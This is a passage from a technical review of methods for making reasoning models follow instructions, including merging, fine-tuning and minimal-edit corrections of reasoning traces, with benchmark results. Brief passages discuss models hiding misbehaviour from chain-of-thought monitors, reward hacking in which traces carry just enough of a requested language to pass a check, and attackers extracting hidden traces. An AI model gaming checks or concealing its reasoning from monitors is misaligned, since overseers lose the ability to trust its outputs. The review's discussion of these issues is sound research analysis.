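The mathematics average rose by four points after merging, but most of that rise comes from a few problems. The merged model solved three more problems on AIME 2024, two more on AIME 2025 and two more on AMC 2023. Those seven problems account for 3.6 of the four points, because these small tests count as much in the average as GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems. The results are therefore weak evidence that merging improved mathematical accuracy, though they are good evidence that it did no great harm.

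The ten-point gain on GPQA, about 20 of 198 questions, is harder to attribute to chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that better adherence improves the reasoning itself. In one of their examples, the original model's trace correctly identified option C but its final answer was A, while the merged model answered C. A judging model also rated the merged model's answers as more consistent with their traces, but it was given the correct solutions, which may have biased its ratings toward correct answers.

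They also ran MathIF and counted the answers that were both correct and compliant.

| Model | Constraints satisfied | Correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 48.81 | 40.95 | 19.76 |
| Reasoning | 25.86 | 53.81 | 12.62 |
| RAIN-Merging | 35.10 | 54.76 | 20.48 |

The merge closed 40% of the gap in hard accuracy without lowering correctness. The merged model's answers were both correct and compliant with the instructions on 86 of the 420 problems, compared with 53 for the reasoning model and 83 for the instruction-tuned model. For someone who needs both on problems like these, the merged model is only slightly better than the instruction-tuned one.

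### What each stage contributes

Removing either stage made the merged model worse:

| Version | Instruction average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Marker protection only | 46.58 | 54.92 |
| Attention scaling only | 47.62 | 52.44 |
| Both | 48.11 | 55.59 |

Marker protection matters mainly for reasoning. Without it, the general average falls by 3.15 points and the instruction average by only 0.49. Attention scaling matters more for adherence, where it adds 1.53 points. Protecting the markers more strictly by using more reasoning traces for calibration gradually lowered adherence. Adding too much of the vector was more harmful, with reasoning scores falling sharply once $\lambda$ exceeded 1.

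### Other sizes and agent tasks

Huang and colleagues repeated the merge with four other R1 distillations. The table gives each model's average score on the four instruction tests, the share restored relative to its instruction-tuned counterpart, and its average mathematics score.

| R1 distillation | Adherence | Instruct model | Share restored | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 32.97 → 34.97 | 37.10 | 48% | 41.62 → 45.87 |
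| Llama 8B | 46.97 → 49.73 | 53.23 | 44% | 60.21 → 61.95 |
| Qwen 14B | 53.02 → 56.26 | 56.89 | 84% | 72.31 → 74.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 56.05 → 56.93 | 57.11 | 83% | 68.00 → 75.67 |

The 83% for the largest model amounts to less than one point, because the reasoning model already scored close to its instruction-tuned counterpart. On IFEval, it gained four prompts. Part of its large gain in mathematics may be due to a poor test run before merging, because the starting score was oddly low, below that of the 14-billion-parameter model.

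Each agent test ran the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the merged model's success rate was 25%, up from 22%. In WebShop, where the model has to find and buy a suitable product, its score was 29.42, up from 26.63. The ALFWorld gain is only three tasks out of 100 and could easily be chance.

### Fine-tuning without traces, then merging

Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, use merging to solve a different problem. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on ordinary prompt-answer pairs, which contain no reasoning traces, can teach it a new task but can also make it stop reasoning. They therefore blend the fine-tuned model with the original, keeping as much of the fine-tuning as possible as long as the blended model still writes a trace for every calibration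 prompt.

Four models were trained on Rust programming and on summarisation. Merging raised the average score by 5.56 points on Rust and 2.56 on summaries compared with the original models, and adapting a model cost less than $10. These scores measure task performance. Instruction adherence was measured only by IFBench, one of three tests used to check for damage to other abilities.

On that test, three models improved by 2 to 4 points after Rust training and merging, but Olmo 3 7B fell from 40.3% to 35.8%. After summarisation training all four fell, with Olmo 3 dropping from 43.3% to 36.5%. Olmo 3 had kept reasoning throughout its fine-tuning, so the procedure had nothing to repair and used the fine-tuned model unchanged. A model can evidently keep writing reasoning traces while its adherence declines. Feng and colleagues did not train on constrained instructions, so it is unknown whether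 their recipe could restore adherence with data chosen for that purpose.

### What merging requires

Merging is quick enough to try in an afternoon and needs no reward function, which removes the main opportunity for reward hacking. RAIN-Merging still uses a checker and a judging model to prepare its 365 instruction examples.

A suitable second model is harder to find. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that merged models keep the abilities of their source models most reliably when the source models are similar in size and their tasks are related. The second model must also follow instructions better than the first. DeepSeek built its 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillations from Qwen2.5-Math, but the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math followed instructions no better than the distillations. Huang and colleagues used the general Qwen2.5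 instruction models instead, so their main experiment doesn't strictly meet the condition of a shared base. The merge still worked, perhaps because the two families are closely related.

A more elaborate merging formula does not make up for a poorly matched pair of models. *MI-Distillation* (2026) merged QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found that TIES, which resolves conflicts between the models' weights, beat simple interpolation at some ratios and lost at others. *ACLArena* (2026) merged models trained for different skills. Giving more weight to the instruction-following model produced the best adherence but weaker results on other skills, and no fixed set of merging weights preserved every skill.

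Merging also requires the weights of both models and usually those of their base. People who can only access a model through a provider's service can't merge it, and if a company publishes only its finished reasoning model, outsiders don't have the matching instruction-tuned model to merge it with.

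## Training models to obey instructions about their own reasoning

Apart from length budgets, the fixes described so far were designed for constraints on the final answer. Users sometimes have instructions for the reasoning trace too, such as writing it in Hindi so that they can check it, or in JSON so that a program can read it. Merging a reasoning model with an ordinary instruction-tuned model can teach it little about following these instructions, because the instruction-tuned model writes no trace.

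In the best result to date, training on corrections of one or two tokens raised Qwen3-32B's adherence to instructions about its reasoning trace from 13% to 97%, while its score on olympiad problems fell by only two points. But the olympiad prompts contained no instructions about the trace, so the score could fall further when the model has to follow one.

### Adherence in the trace and in the answer

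Kwon, Zhu and colleagues released *ReasonIF* in October 2025. It has 300 questions, from primary-school mathematics to AIME and GPQA, each with one instruction about the reasoning trace. The instructions are of six types: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a given disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capital letters, or avoid commas.

Kwon and colleagues tested six open models on these questions in two ways, applying the instruction either to the trace or to reasoning the model had to write out in its answer. Average adherence was 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the answer. The best model, a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, scored 25.0% and 78.7%. No model wrote a compliant trace in JSON or in capitals, although DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language.

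Reasoning written out in the answer should be easier to format than the search for a solution, because it is usually a tidy account of a solution the model has already found. Kwon and colleagues tested whether models struggle because they don't know which part of their output counts as reasoning. They named the reasoning markers in the prompt for three models, and adherence hardly changed.

The word limits are also strict. Kwon and colleagues set them so that a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's unrestricted traces would pass, and that model typically wrote the shortest traces of the six models. A wordier model that ignored the limit would pass less than a fifth of the time.

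A model that answers directly has no reasoning trace to compare with, so the share restored can't be calculated for any of this, though the loss of accuracy still can.

Not everyone wants models to follow instructions about their reasoning traces more often. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that frontier models followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. OpenAI finds this reassuring because it suggests that models would also struggle to hide misbehaviour from a monitor that reads the trace.

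### A second attempt, and fine-tuning

When a trace broke its instruction, Kwon and colleagues first tried showing the model the trace, telling it that it had not complied, and asking the question again. Adherence rose by 16.6 points on average, but every model stayed below 45%.

Even without feedback, a second attempt would have raised the score, because only failed prompts were retried. If every prompt had the same 15.6% chance of success, a retry would add 0.844 × 0.156, or about 13 points. The chances clearly differ between prompts here, so it would add less, and the feedback probably helped a little beyond luck. However, the largest gain was on word limits, which a shorter trace can meet whether or not the model was following them, and Kwon and colleagues point out that models often wrote less the second time because they were reasoning about the earlier attempt.

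Their other remedy was supervised fine-tuning. They collected GPT-OSS-20B's own responses to other prompts and rewrote the reasoning traces to follow the instructions. They used simple rules for capitals, commas, JSON and disclaimers, and GPT-4o for languages and word limits. They truncated any traces that were still too long. About 95% of the rewritten traces followed their instructions.

| Training of GPT-OSS-20B | Adherence in the trace | Correct answers |
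|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 238 examples | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 953 examples | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Training on the first 238 examples raised adherence by 16 points and lowered accuracy by 4. Training on all 953 raised adherence by 33 points and lowered accuracy by 9. In both cases, the model lost about one point of accuracy for every four points of adherence it gained. With the smaller set, JSON adherence reached only 9%, and adherence to word limits fell. Adherence to word limits recovered to 38% with the larger set.

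Kwon and colleagues blame overfitting for the lost accuracy, since the training prompts differed from the test questions. At least two other causes are possible. The accuracy tests kept the instructions in the prompt, so a model that had learned to keep its trace short may have solved fewer problems simply because it reasoned at less length. The rewriting may also have damaged the training examples. When a trace was cut off at the word limit and followed by the original answer, the model was trained on an answer that the remaining reasoning didn't reach.

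In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve adherence in the trace because models often copy private information into their traces even when told not to, and an attacker can sometimes get a model to reveal a hidden trace. They took DeepSeek-R1's solutions to primary-school problems and had another model rewrite the traces to follow instructions that didn't mention privacy, such as reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein.

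Training on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's adherence on IFEval from 39% to 76% in the trace but lowered it from 87% to 47% in the answer. Puerto and colleagues therefore trained two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that a program can load and unload. The program uses one while the model writes the trace and the other while it writes the answer. With both adapters, Qwen3-8B scored 76% in the trace and 86% in the answer.

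The swap did not prevent a drop in mathematical accuracy. On MathIF without its primary-school problems, Qwen3-8B's adherence in the trace rose from 37% to 62%, but its correct answers fell from 41% to 23%. All six models lost between 13 and 19 points of accuracy. On a test of whether models keep passwords and the information behind them private, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 41% to 93%, so someone who cares mainly about privacy might still accept the lower accuracy.

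### Correcting only the first mistake

Both groups trained their models to imitate every token of whole traces. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train only on the places where the model went wrong.

The model first writes a trace as usual. A program called the *editor* finds the first point at which the trace breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible. The model then continues from the corrected text. If it breaks the instruction again, the editor makes another correction, up to ten times. Yakovleva and colleagues discard traces that still don't comply.

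Suppose an instruction forbids commas and the model writes "First, add the two numbers". The editor replaces the comma with "add", and the model continues from "First add". The editor extends the correction only while the model would otherwise return to its original text. The average correction is shorter than two tokens.

In one example, the model has to reason in Chinese and answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, so the editor replaces the first words with a little Chinese, and repeats this until the model continues in Chinese by itself. The model then writes the final answer in Chinese too, so a last correction switches the answer to English. The final output follows the instruction, and the model wrote almost all of it.

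Let $E$ be the set of corrected tokens in an output and $C$ the set of tokens the model wrote after corrections. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\log \pi(y_t^{*}\mid s_t) \;+\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t\in C} D_t,$$

where $\pi(y_t^{*}\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the corrected token $y_t^{*}$ after the text $s_t$ before it. $D_t$ measures how far the model's prediction at token $t$ has drifted from that of the original model. The first term makes the corrections more probable, and the second discourages changes elsewhere.

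If a 2,000-token trace has three two-token corrections, the first term covers only those six tokens. In ordinary fine-tuning on the same trace, they would be 0.3% of the targets, and nearly all the rest would be text the model already tends to write.

Scripts can make the corrections for capitals, commas and word limits, while GPT-5 makes them for languages, disclaimers and malformed JSON. In the *offline* version, Yakovleva and colleagues correct one fixed set of outputs from the original model. In the *online* version, they keep collecting and correcting new outputs as the model improves, so the corrections match the mistakes it still makes.

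In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a similar method to get correct answers. A model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes one replacement step. They tested this on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 128 times each. The model solved 80 of them at least once when it continued from the replacement step, compared with 29 when it continued from its original step. Correcting a single step can therefore change the outcome. But this method needs a known solution, while an editor for trace instructions needs only a way to detect violations.

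### Where the accuracy cost comes from

Yakovleva and colleagues compared five ways of training Qwen3-32B on the six ReasonIF instruction types. They measured accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, 400 olympiad-level problems that they never used for training. "New prompts" are different requests with the same instruction types, and "new instructions" are three types absent from training. The table gives percentages, averaged over three training runs for the trained models.

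| Training of Qwen3-32B | ReasonIF, trace | New prompts | New instructions | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating its own corrected traces | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| Imitating GPT-5 | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Offline corrections | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
| Online corrections | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

Imitating GPT-5 and training on offline corrections led to similar adherence (92% and 87%), but imitation lowered accuracy by 18 points and offline corrections by only 4. Most of the accuracy loss from imitation therefore can't be an unavoidable result of learning to follow instructions about the trace. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between how GPT-5 and Qwen3 reason. That seems likely, although GPT-5's responses may also have been shorter than Qwen3's usual traces and trained the model to reason less. Comparing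 trace lengths before and after training would test this.

The online version did better than the offline one on both measures, but its two-point lead in mathematics amounts to only eight problems. It scored below the original model by an equally small margin, which could be due to chance.

The damage from imitation barely showed on an easier test. The model that had imitated GPT-5 answered 94% of the ReasonIF questions correctly without their instructions, compared with 96% for the original model. Those questions came from the same sources as the training problems.

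Other experiments suggest that imitation damages a model's other abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models to follow IFEval constraints and measured the effect on their other abilities. Imitating a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised adherence more than GRPO did but caused much larger losses elsewhere. They attributed GRPO's smaller losses to its use of the model's own current outputs. Fine-tuning also did far less harm when they collected new examples from the model before each pass through the data. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model forgets more the further its predictions on the new task drift from the original model's. Imitating a larger model caused a similar loss in the PARIF experiments.

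Training on the model's own traces is not enough, however. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces as the offline version (second row of the table) did not reduce accuracy, but adherence reached only 40%. The two versions differ mainly in which tokens they train on, so the offline version's focus on the corrections accounts for most of the difference in adherence.

GRPO also preserved the olympiad score, but it can only reinforce what the model sometimes gets right. Qwen3-32B never reasoned in JSON before or after GRPO. Corrections supply the missing text directly, and they raised JSON adherence to 75% with the offline version and 95% with the online one. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, overall adherence rose from 8% to 13% with GRPO and to 96% with online corrections. Yakovleva and colleagues did not measure that model's accuracy.

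### The cost of following the instruction

Yakovleva and colleagues measured accuracy with the trace instructions removed. Their figures therefore show how much ability the model lost in training, but not how well it solves problems while following an instruction about its trace.

The loss of accuracy can be large even without training. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the trace with a sentence in the requested language, much like the early reminders for constraints. For the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation on AIME problems in 11 languages, the share of traces in the right language rose from 46% to 98%, but the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 17%. On primary-school problems, the model's accuracy rose slightly. Its weights did not change, so the AIME loss came from the inserted sentence or from reasoning in a weaker language. *LANG*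 (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where prompting raised language consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% and lowered accuracy by 11.3%.

Training can reduce this loss of accuracy if it also rewards correct answers. *Think Natively* (2025) rewards a model for solving the problem and for staying in the user's language. After two rounds of training, its models solved problems while staying in the user's language more often than the original R1 distillations solved them in any language. But *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that this method often produced traces full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the requested language to pass the language check. Some of the apparent success may therefore be reward hacking.

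A simple test is missing for the edit-trained Qwen3-32B. It would rerun the olympiad problems with an instruction about the trace and count both correct answers and compliant traces. Requiring the trace to be in capitals or Hindi would probably reduce accuracy more than requiring a closing disclaimer, which leaves the earlier reasoning unchanged.

### Instructions the model has not practised

Online corrections gave the best results on the six instruction types the model practised, but the model followed only 34% of instructions of new types, half as many as the offline version did. The three new types required a draft answer between tags, four labelled sections in a fixed order, or a comparison of two approaches before choosing one. On the instruction to compare approaches, the offline version scored 89% and the online version 38%.

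The online version's weakness is with new kinds of instruction, since it still scored 95% when familiar instructions came with unfamiliar prompts. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that its corrections became too narrow, because once the model had stopped making its most common mistakes, the remaining corrections covered details of the six practised instruction types. The offline version keeps training on the full range of the original model's mistakes.

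The offline version's transfer to new instruction types is fragile. When Yakovleva and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, adherence to new types fell from 68% to 30%, while adherence to the practised types barely changed, at 85%. Learning to follow instructions about the trace in general seems to depend on preserving the rest of the model's behaviour. This doesn't explain the online version's weakness, because that version had the same penalty.

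A developer who knows every instruction in advance should prefer the online version. For a general assistant, the offline version looks better despite its slightly lower mathematics score, because users will write instructions that the model wasn't trained on. Training on more than six types of instruction might remove the need to choose.

### Teaching a model to draft, review and revise

Following an instruction about the trace could also improve the final answer if the instruction describes a useful way of working. Yakovleva and colleagues tested this on IFEval with online corrections. They instructed the model to draft its answer in the trace, check the draft against each requirement, and revise it if it failed any.

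Each of the 3,000 training prompts had one constraint: a limit on the number of words in capitals, a requirement to answer entirely in capitals, or a list of forbidden words. The editor, GPT-5.4, restored the procedure whenever the model abandoned it. It also corrected reviews that missed a violation and revisions that failed to fix one. Qwen3-32B never completed the procedure before training, but did so in 92% of responses afterwards.

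The table gives the percentage of constraints satisfied, averaged over constraint types. The original model did not receive the procedure.

| Constraint types | Constraints per prompt | Original | Trained, without procedure | Trained, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | One | 85 | 89 | 96 |
| Practised | Several | 81 | 85 | 85 |
| Other | One | 93 | 93 | 91 |
| Other | Several | 90 | 89 | 88 |

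On single constraints of the practised types, adherence rose by 11 points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 19). Asking for the procedure accounted for 7 of those points. This is more direct evidence that checking helps than Light-IF's results, because the same trained model ran with and without the procedure. But the procedure helped only with single constraints of practised types. It added nothing for those types when the prompt had several constraints, and on other types it lowered adherence by one or two points, which could be chance.

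The model missed most of the mistakes when it reviewed the drafts. Of 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, it flagged and revised only 18%, or about 114. It succeeded in 62% of those revisions, repairing roughly 70 drafts, or one in nine of the faulty drafts. If it had caught every faulty draft and repaired them at the same rate, it would have fixed about 390.

A model that can follow a checking procedure may therefore still be bad at checking. When a program can verify a constraint, an application could run that program on the draft and put the result in the trace, so the model would only have to revise the draft. The model would still have to check requirements such as tone itself.

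This experiment used a single training run, and Yakovleva and colleagues report no mathematics scores for the resulting model. How much accuracy the model lost, if any, is unknown, as is how drafting and reviewing every answer affects performance on problems that already need a long trace.
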